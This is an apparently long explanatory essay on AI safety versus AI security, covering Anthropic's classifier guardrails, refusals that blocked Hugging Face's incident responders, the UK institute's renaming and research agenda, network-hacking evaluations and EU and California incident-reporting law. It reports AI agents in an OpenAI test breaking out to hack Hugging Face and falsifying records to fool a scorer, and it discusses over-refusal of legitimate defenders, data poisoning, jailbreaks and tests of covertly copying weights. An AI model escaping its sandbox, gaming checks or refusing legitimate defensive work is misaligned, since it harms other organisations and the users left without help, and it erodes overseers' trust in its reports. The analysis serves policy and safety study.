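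In the final version, the first check is a "probe" that costs almost nothing, because it reuses numbers Claude has already computed while writing. At each token it calculates

*p* = σ(*W* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the list of Claude's internal values, *W* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Averaging over neighbouring tokens keeps one odd word from setting off an alarm. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system then combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

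Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Computing cost compared with the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
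| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one second | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is large and hard to dispute. According to Anthropic, the final version adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model. There is much weaker evidence that it resists attacks better than the two versions before it. One more discovery would have doubled its rate and made it the worst of the three. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version or the one immediately before it, but outside experts then found one for the latter, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

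Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures come from different kinds of measurement. The older design, rebuilt for the new comparison, refused 0.073% of real traffic, so by that measure refusals fell by about a third.

Either way, 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and most users will rarely notice. But the refusals aren't spread evenly across topics. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more for chemistry questions, and the probe in the newer system flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. A doctor treating a poisoned patient may need to ask about the same substances the classifier is meant to detect. If the system refused her every time, the average refusal rate would barely change, because it also covers a great many requests for things like recipes and cover letters.

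### The refusals Hugging Face met

In July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators ran into the same problem with guardrails against hacking. They first tried to reconstruct the attack from their log of the intruder's actions using leading commercial models, which meant sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

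The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model with open weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers, which kept the stolen credentials mentioned in the log from leaving the company. The model helped them finish in hours work that would usually take days. The refusals do not seem to have delayed the discovery of the break-in. Perrigo (2026) writes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that Hugging Face could detect the break-in only with the Chinese model, but the company's account describes the refusals as a problem in the analysis after the break-in was detected.

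OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test, so the agents could attack freely. When the victim investigated the intrusion, guardrails on commercial models stopped it from reading the evidence. Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting efforts to secure software.

In a post that Forlini quotes, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued more broadly that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models will do, because refusing only makes the United States less competitive. This argument is persuasive for reading logs, since a refusal that sends the user to a free model of similar ability prevents very little harm. But it doesn't extend to tasks that only the leading closed models can do, and Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

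### Why the words may not show the purpose

Suppose an investigator copies a command from a log and asks a model what the command does. An attacker who found the same command online might ask the same question in the same words. If the model has only that text to go on, it can't help the investigator while refusing the attacker.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

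odds of a defender, given the text = odds beforehand × *P*(text | defender) / *P*(text | attacker).

If defenders and attackers are equally likely to send the text, the last fraction is 1 and reading the text gives no information about which of them sent it. If 99 of every 100 people who send such a command are defenders, refusing everyone turns away 99 defenders to stop one attacker, while answering everyone helps that attacker. A more accurate classifier would not remove this tradeoff.

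The investigator could explain that she is responding to a break-in, but the burglar could give the same explanation. It has the same weakness as the checksum, which Eve could recompute for her forged message. To tell the investigator from the burglar, the provider needs something an impostor can't easily produce, such as proof of identity.

The text of a request reveals more about the user's intent when one side, attackers or defenders, has much more use for the answer. Few defenders need a model to write new ransomware, so a developer can refuse those requests without hindering much legitimate work. Few legitimate users need help making a restricted chemical in bulk either, which is one reason classifiers can work fairly well against chemical weapons. Computer security is harder because security professionals routinely analyze attacks and sometimes rebuild them.

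### Verified access

The main remedy on offer is to relax the guardrails for people who have shown that they are defenders. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that access should depend on who is asking, because hacking tools are useful for both attack and defence. OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April OpenAI extended it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. Those with the highest level of access could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses less security work and can examine programs without their source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI still restricts some requests from verified users.

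Anthropic was more cautious that spring. It gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). For its other models, it runs a free Cyber Verification Program, which now has three levels of access. People don't need to join to review code, fix known flaws or sort through security alerts. However, Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt unverified users who check whether a flaw is exploitable or analyse malicious software. Hugging Face was doing something close to analysing malicious software.

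Verification takes time, and a company under attack has little of it. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Graham Helton describes waiting a few days for Anthropic's approval. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes an approval that took three hours. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's network in less than 13 hours, so even a three-hour approval would have taken nearly a quarter of that time. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its scheme only after the break-in, and urged other defenders to apply before they need it.

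Clement Delangue of Hugging Face told Forlini, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." His company sells services built around open models, but his complaint has substance, because under verified access a private company decides who counts as a defender. AppSec Santa's impression from the early approvals is that Anthropic looks for published work and a connection to a particular organisation. An established security firm can easily show both, but a hospital's two-person computer department probably can't, even though extortion gangs often target hospitals.

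Privacy is another difficulty. An earlier version of Anthropic's rules required members of its programme to let the company retain their data. A victim whose logs are full of working passwords may not want to send those logs to anyone, let alone have them stored. Approval for the programme would have ended the refusals Hugging Face met, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the passwords to an outside company.

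Verifying a user's identity also doesn't prove what they intend to do. A verified professional may commit crimes on the side, and an intruder may steal a verified account. Contractors had already obtained a key to Mythos Preview in April. Helton was still barred from writing ransomware after his approval, but he thought the controls looked more like a suggestion than a firm barrier. Verification does make misuse riskier for the user, because the provider knows whose account it was and can close it.

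Verified access may still be useful, but a defender would be unwise to rely on it alone. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model that can run on their own computers. That suits a company with plenty of hardware better than it suits the hospital, which might have to arrange for a security firm to do the work.

The value of refusing the public while admitting verified defenders depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, which Perrigo says is usually estimated at three to six months. During that time, defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool, but only if the provider has already given them access. Once an open model can do the same task, a closed model's refusal mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules, because criminals can download the open one.

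## Why Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government's main stated reason was that people could use AI to make weapons, break into computers or commit fraud. Refusals and classifiers are meant to prevent the same misuse. Most of the institute's work continued under the new name. The institute tests leading models, often before their release, and helped run the experiment with 250 poisoned documents.

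### The announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle added that the name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He also argued on economic grounds that businesses will only use AI if they trust it.

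The government gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. He said Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly.

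The institute would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also said the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That seems inconsistent with the UK government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the likely subjects of the first evaluations. Kyle may have been right about how the staff spent their time, but the government had planned for them to cover more subjects. Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, objected to the narrower remit, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

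Britain may also have had a diplomatic motive. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* notes that Britain and the United States had just declined, at a summit in Paris, to sign a declaration calling for "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. At the same summit, the American vice president, JD Vance, had put growth ahead of safety regulation. The timing alone can't establish that Britain dropped the word "safety" to please Washington, and Kyle never said that it did.

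### The government's own definitions

In the founding paper, the government defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI. The harms could be deliberate or accidental, and physical, psychological, social or economic. It defined AI security as protecting AI systems from malicious people who might disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. The institute was to work on both.

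By these definitions, every example Kyle gave to support the word "security" belongs to AI safety. If a terrorist gets a recipe for nerve gas from a chatbot, the danger is to people, not to the chatbot. The government would have called that a deliberate harm from AI in 2023, but by 2025 it was using "security" to mean security from AI.

| Problem | Under the 2023 definitions | After the renaming |
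|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a chemical weapon | Safety | Kept, and given as a reason for the new name |
| Criminals use a model for fraud or abuse images | Safety | Expanded, with a new team |
| People lose control of an advanced system | Safety | Kept |
| A model discriminates against a group | Safety | No longer a focus |
| An attacker poisons a model's training data | Security | Kept |

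The institute's new remit included risks that don't involve an attacker, such as loss of control. Kyle told the conference that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) repeated a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people.

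Many readers took the new name to mean a move into cybersecurity, as TechRadar did in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. The mistake is understandable, because the experts Axios spoke to all agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacking, data breaches and poisoning. They disagreed only about "safety". The government had also been working separately on that kind of protection, under the name "cyber security of AI", as a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website shows.

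### What the institute studies now

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. It lists seven examples of its research areas, and the last column of the table shows which kind of security each one mainly concerns.

| Research area | Main question | Kind of security |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | How much can AI help with cyber-attacks? | From AI |
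| Safeguards | How well do current protections prevent misuse? | Both |
| Alignment | How reliably do AI systems behave as intended? | From AI |
| Control | How can people oversee systems that are somewhat misaligned? | From AI |
| Autonomy | Could AI copy itself or evade attempts to control it? | From AI |
| Human influence | Could AI sway people's views and make them less independent? | From AI |
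| Societal resilience | How can society cope as AI spreads through critical sectors? | From AI |

Some of the AI Security Institute's research has little to do with spies or criminals. In *Our Research Agenda*, its human influence team planned to study whether people who ask AI for advice about their health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. GPT-4o's flattery raised the same question, though no attacker was involved. The team also studies one-sided emotional bonds between users and chatbots.

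The societal resilience team lists health risks from unreliable AI outputs among its possible dangers. An assistant that underestimates the risk of heart attacks in women would be a clear example, but it would also be a case of bias, which the institute doesn't focus on. Whether its researchers would study such a fault might therefore depend on how someone described it.

The safeguards team handles most of the institute's work on attacks against AI systems. It tries to get around models' refusals and filters, and it tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. It also published AgentHarm, a set of tests that measures whether agents carry out malicious tasks. Leading models complied surprisingly often, even without a jailbreak. The team also works on data poisoning, prompt injection and direct tampering with a model's weights.

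One of the autonomy tests involves both kinds of security. The model has to copy a set of weights while completing a legitimate task, without a second model detecting it. The test involves both because the weights are something a security team would guard, and the system copying them is an AI that was given access to do a job.

The institute's staff still use the word "safety". The AI Security Institute's *UK AISI's Alignment Team* describes their aim as reducing risks to "safety and security" from AI systems outside human control. Ministers also use both words. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), the minister now responsible for AI, called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority".

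### The December 2026 hacking test

The AI Security Institute's best-known tests measure how well models can break into computer networks. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

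That network was small and weakly defended. Its successor, Zero Energy, has stronger protections and no deliberate way in. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a small part in the attack on Hugging Face, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

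The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no security team was watching the network and an error in the setup gave the models a head start. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do as well about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Even so, the improvement since April is very large.

This is a test of security from AI, because the model attacked somebody else's network. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result gives an idea of what a criminal could do after defeating those safeguards or stealing the weights, but not of how hard either would be. The safeguards team studies whether an attacker can defeat a protection, and a government needs both kinds of evidence to decide how worried to be about a model.

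In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September about several incidents that summer in which AI agents had taken serious actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of them, and the institute had reported another. An agent that can break into a well-protected network is dangerous whether someone orders it to or it does so without being told to, while pursuing another goal. The same test can measure the ability behind both dangers, which is a practical argument for keeping work on misuse and misalignment in one organisation, whatever its name.

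### The American institute

The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, dropping "safety" without adding "security". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, had told Axios in February that he feared people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue.

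National security is nevertheless a recurring concern in the new centre's list of tasks, which covers both senses of "security". The centre is to write guidelines for protecting AI systems. To protect the country, it is also to test whether models could help with hacking, biological threats or chemical weapons. A third task is to look for backdoors in foreign models. A backdoor is a flaw in the model's integrity, but American officials care about it mainly because it might harm Americans who use the model.

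*Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes the change as a move from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) reports the opposite view, that the institute's core mission continues under a new name. The institute's testing duties support MacKenzie's account. Its duties to assess the state of international competition in AI and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments fit Carvao's better, because they have little to do with preventing harm.

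The two institutes can still work together. In July 2026 they published a joint study of the Chinese model Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One of its tests gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether the model can build a complete working attack.

### Which word should cover the other

Researchers were arguing over the words "safety" and "security" long before Britain renamed its institute. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used "safety" for accidents. Its five problems included harmful side effects and systems that collect a reward without doing the job. It listed security and the abuse of AI separately, as other subjects that deserved attention.

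Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) used "safety" much more broadly. It counted resistance to deliberate attacks, the detection of backdoors and the use of machine learning to defend computer networks as safety problems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also has a wide scope. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, so a criminal's use of a chatbot falls under safety.

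Some security specialists instead treat safety as part of security. Schneier's "security from AI" covers most of what Hendrycks and colleagues would call safety. The British government also used the term this way in March 2025, when it set up a fund for "AI security research". The fund offered grants of up to £200,000 for work that included preventing misuse and keeping AI systems under human oversight and control, so a researcher studying misaligned models could apply without changing the research itself.

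Either "safety" or "security" could reasonably serve as the umbrella term. "Safety" is the more natural word for harm to people, and it doesn't imply an enemy. "Security" is a better reminder that someone may be trying to defeat a protection, and ministers find it easier to defend in a budget. But it also makes harms without an enemy easy to leave out, as happened to bias in Britain. Loss of control has no human enemy either, yet it stayed in the institute's remit. The word "security" made bias easier to drop, but the decision to drop it was political.

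### Has "safety" stretched too far?

Fearnley and Habli, two safety researchers, argue that the meaning of "safety" has stretched. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The institute's founding definition in 2023 went further, adding social and economic harms and applying to whole nations as well as individuals.

An engineer who says a lift is safe can name the injuries it might cause, how likely they are and how much risk the public accepts. If "safety" also covers job losses, distrust of the news and extinction, nobody can say what a safe model would be, because these harms have no common measure and most have no agreed limit. A company can then call itself a leader in AI safety because of its work on the part it finds easiest.

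The best reply is that "safety" has to cover varied harms if anyone is to take responsibility for them. Someone who used the word only for physical accidents might have left GPT-4o's flattery to the people who decide how chatty a product should be. Safety engineers have widened their subject before, since Guide 51 covers harm to property and the environment as well as to people. On this view, a broad term causes few problems if whoever uses it also names the harm, the people at risk and the test.

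That is a fair reply, but people often leave out the second step. Changing "safety" to "security" wouldn't help either, because a body that studies chemical weapons, chatbot companions and the labour market stretches "security" at least as far as "safety".

### Lower standards for military AI

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes the more serious charge that AI companies and some AI safety organisations practise "safety revisionism", replacing established safety methods and terms with vague ones of their own. It argues that this helps armed forces adopt AI quickly, with lower standards than they would demand of other equipment.

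Civil aviation, for example, has an established standard. Regulators generally expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flying hours. Test flights alone could not confirm this rate, because a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure to be 95% sure, which would take a single aircraft more than 300,000 years. Engineers instead analyse how each part can fail and how those failures combine.

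Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, because its design does not determine what it will learn. Developers therefore offer other evidence, such as tests of whether the model can help make a weapon. Those tests are useful, but they don't show whether the model will make dangerous errors. A model without knowledge of dangerous biology may still mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier. If an official approves a model for choosing targets after hearing that it "passed its safety tests", the loose use of "safety" has lowered the standard in the way Khlaaf and Myers West describe.

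Defenders of the newer methods can answer that the old ones were never meant for a general-purpose system that millions of people can talk to. A failure rate per hour doesn't measure whether a model would teach someone to make nerve gas, so researchers had to invent new methods. Defenders can also argue that armies want AI because they expect it to help them win, and would want it regardless of the terminology.

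This answer justifies testing for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't address the main point about weapons. When engineers cannot show that a system meets the limit for a role in which mistakes kill people, the traditional conclusion is that the system shouldn't have that role. New tests for other dangers are no reason to drop that rule. It is harder to know how much the vocabulary itself has affected military decisions, because armed forces publish little about how they approve such systems.

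### One word in Chinese and Russian

English has separate words for safety and security, but the Chinese *anquan* and the Russian *bezopasnost* each mean both. When Britain's institute changed its name in February 2025, a Chinese journalist who used *anquan* for both words would have given it the same name before and after the change.

People who work with nuclear material ran into this problem first. China's nuclear safety regulator has *he anquan*, "nuclear *anquan*", in its name. The Chinese government used the same phrase for the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit, which was about keeping material away from terrorists. In its Chinese publications, the International Atomic Energy Agency avoids the confusion by translating "security" as *anbao*, the word Zhao proposes for AI. In Russian, the agency adds an adjective, calling nuclear security "physical nuclear *bezopasnost*". "Physical" suits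 fences and guards, but it would poorly describe protecting a model from prompt injection.

The difference between safety and security affects what governments will share, as the American officials in Qi and colleagues' account found. A safety procedure for moving a warhead without dropping it is of little use to a thief, but a lock's design may help someone open it.

The New York Times article *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) described a case of this. American officials debated whether to give Pakistan the technology for code locks that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a weapon, and decided against it. Pakistan worried that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling its weapons. The United States did supply simpler help, such as training and night-vision equipment.

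Suppose an American official offers China cooperation on AI *anquan*. The official may mean a test for whether chatbots flatter vulnerable users, which both countries could publish without risk. The Chinese side may expect details of how American laboratories protect their model weights, or may suspect that the Americans want to learn how Chinese laboratories protect theirs. Either misunderstanding could end the talks before anyone discussed the test.

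English speakers can create the same difficulty by putting everything under "security". Kyle's reason for withholding some test results makes sense for a list of working jailbreaks, but much less for a finding that a model gives bad medical advice, which hospitals in every country could use. An institute that handles both kinds of result has to decide case by case which are dangerous to publish, and having "security" in its name will tend to push it towards secrecy.

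## How the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 divide the duties

A government institute can study misuse and misalignment whether it calls the work AI safety or AI security. A company needs to know more exactly what the law requires, because a duty to prevent theft of its model does not oblige it to prevent the model from harming the public. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, impose both kinds of duty. SB 53 has since inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

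### Article 15: mistakes in one paragraph, attacks in the next

Article 15 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Their instructions must state how accurate they are. High-risk systems are those used where a failure could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The Act lists emergency triage among these uses, so the hospital's assistant would qualify.

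Paragraph 4 deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they begin in the system or around it. It suggests backups and fail-safe plans, which would address the burst pipe. It also covers systems that keep learning after release. If nurses followed the assistant's low ratings for women with heart attacks, and those decisions became its next training records, the assistant would learn its own mistake again. The maker must eliminate such loops or reduce them as far as possible.

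Paragraph 5 deals with unauthorised outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the maker must guard against:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples, inputs designed to cause a mistake
- attacks on confidentiality
- "model flaws", an odd entry, since a flaw is something an attacker uses and not an attack.

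Prompt injection is missing from the list, but it probably counts as an input designed to cause a mistake.

According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Article 15 therefore separates the two subjects mainly by whether there is an attacker, much as machine learning researchers do when they study robustness.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest are for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 gives their developers four duties:

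1. Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find systemic risks.
2. Assess and reduce those risks.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".
4. Provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical equipment it runs on.

Only the last of these is plainly about the security of AI. The first uses an attacker's methods, but its purpose is to protect the public.

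Article 55 leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed. The code's Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments, including one on safety measures and one on security measures. The safety measures include filtering training data, teaching a model to refuse, and monitoring how people use it. The security measures protect the model's weights against theft and unauthorised access. A developer has to state which attackers it means to stop, and RAND's levels are similarly defined by the attackers they are meant to stop.

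The Code also expects safety measures to withstand jailbreaks, so Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers would count as a safety measure. Article 15 would class them as cybersecurity, because they defend against maliciously crafted inputs. This difference arises because the Code classifies measures by what they protect and Article 15 by whom they protect against. A company that assigned its staff according to one document would therefore have some of them in the wrong department under the other.

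According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission presents the Code as a practical way to comply with the Act, but signing it does not prove that a company complies. Only official "harmonised standards" create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write them for general-purpose models.

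### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and entered into force three days later, less than a week before those rules would have started to apply.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce it and impose fines since August 2026. |
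| Code of Practice | Voluntary, and available to signatories now |
| Article 15, for stand-alone high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, for AI built into regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |

The delay was partly due to unfinished standards. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

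As a triage system, the hospital's assistant would come under the 2027 date, but the National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of the regulated products with a separate deferral. If the assistant is also a medical device, either date could apply. Until one of those dates arrives, the hospital can't rely on Article 15 for protection against mistakes or poisoned records, although the EU's existing rules for medical devices still apply.

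### What California requires for unreleased weights

SB 53 covers a narrower group. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither the hospital nor the firm that built its assistant would normally be among them.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects for the plan. One is how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers integrity and confidentiality but not availability, and it includes threats from employees as well as outside hackers.

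SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. A developer could comply with a plan that promises to stop only amateurs, as long as it carries the plan out. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own plan when it released a coding model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, described the law's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", then follow it and be honest about it, according to Fortune (2026).

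Under SB 53, a company that breaks its plan can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The law doesn't define "unreleased". Weights most likely count as unreleased until the developer publishes them, even if millions of customers use the model through a website. A narrower reading would end the duty when the product went on sale, but that would make little sense, since a thief would gain as much from copying the weights afterward.

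### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

| Clause | What has to happen | Attack on a model, or harm by one? |
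|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights | Someone gets at, alters or copies the weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury. | An attack on the model, but reportable only once it hurts somebody |
| 2. Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. | Harm by a model, with or without a criminal using it |
| 3. Loss of control | The developer loses control of the model, and a person dies or suffers an injury. | Harm by a model |
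| 4. Deception | The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. | Danger from a model; nobody needs to have suffered harm |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

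California's clause on model weights requires a developer to report a theft only once it has caused harm, which may be long afterwards. By then the developer may be unable to connect the injury to its weights, because a thief can run the copy in secret. A report on the day of the theft would give the authorities a chance to warn likely victims.

SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader version of the same clause, which also includes damage to property. This version mainly helps determine which employees the law protects, and it doesn't widen the developer's duty to report.

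### One developer, three incidents

Suppose one large developer sells a model in both the EU and California, has signed the Code and exceeds both computing thresholds. In the first incident, a thief copies the weights. In the second, a saboteur plants 250 documents in the training data, and the developer finds the backdoor after a hospital has started using the model for triage. In the third, agents under test break into another company and copy its private data. Nobody has been injured so far.

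| Incident | EU duty | EU report | California duty | California report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model | Adequate cybersecurity (Article 55) | Unclear under the Act; within five days under the Code | Follow its own plan for protecting weights | No, unless someone dies or is hurt |
| Poisoned model | Testing and risk reduction now (Article 55); Article 15 for the triage system later | Probably not before serious harm, unless it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code | Unclear whether poisoning "modifies" the weights | No, and unclear even if a patient is hurt |
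| Agents that break in | Assess and reduce systemic risks, if the Act covers the test | Disputed | Manage risks from internal use | No, judging by the Hugging Face case |

The Act's definition of a serious incident does not clearly cover the theft of a model. As quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it lists results that include death, serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and "serious harm to property or the environment". A copied file might count as harm to property, but the developer still has the original. The definition also refers to an AI system malfunctioning, and a stolen model still works normally. The Code is clearer, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and citing the copying of weights as an example.

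SB 53 doesn't directly address training data, and the saboteur who poisoned the model never touched the weights themselves. A prosecutor could argue that planting the documents modified the weights without permission, and the developer could answer that the law protects only a finished file. If the prosecutor's argument failed, the clause on weights wouldn't apply even if a patient died, and calling a backdoor a loss of control would be a stretch. Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly covers data poisoning, so it would settle whether the maker of the triage system had a duty, but only once the postponed rules apply.

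**The agents.** California has already decided a case like this one. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, a senior official from the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so three of the four clauses did not apply.

The clause on deception is harder to dismiss. The law's exception for evaluations appears only in this clause and covers only those designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exception when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

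The agents falsified some records of their work, but their reasoning was mostly about fooling an automatic scorer. A regulator could reasonably conclude that they were not trying to subvert OpenAI's monitoring, or that the falsified records did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. But that is a judgement about the facts, and the state made it without the power to demand OpenAI's account in an incident report.

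OpenAI connected its test with the break-in on 20 July. If the incident had been reportable, counting from that date, OpenAI would have had until about 4 August to tell California, and the Code's five days would have ended on 25 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before either deadline. But it had missed or failed to act on warnings since May, and one could argue that it should have discovered the incident sooner.

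KQED notes that California's data breach rules require hacked companies, in this case Hugging Face, to disclose what happened. No equivalent rule required OpenAI to disclose that its models had done the hacking.

### The European dispute over the same break-in

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026) doubts in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act required the report.

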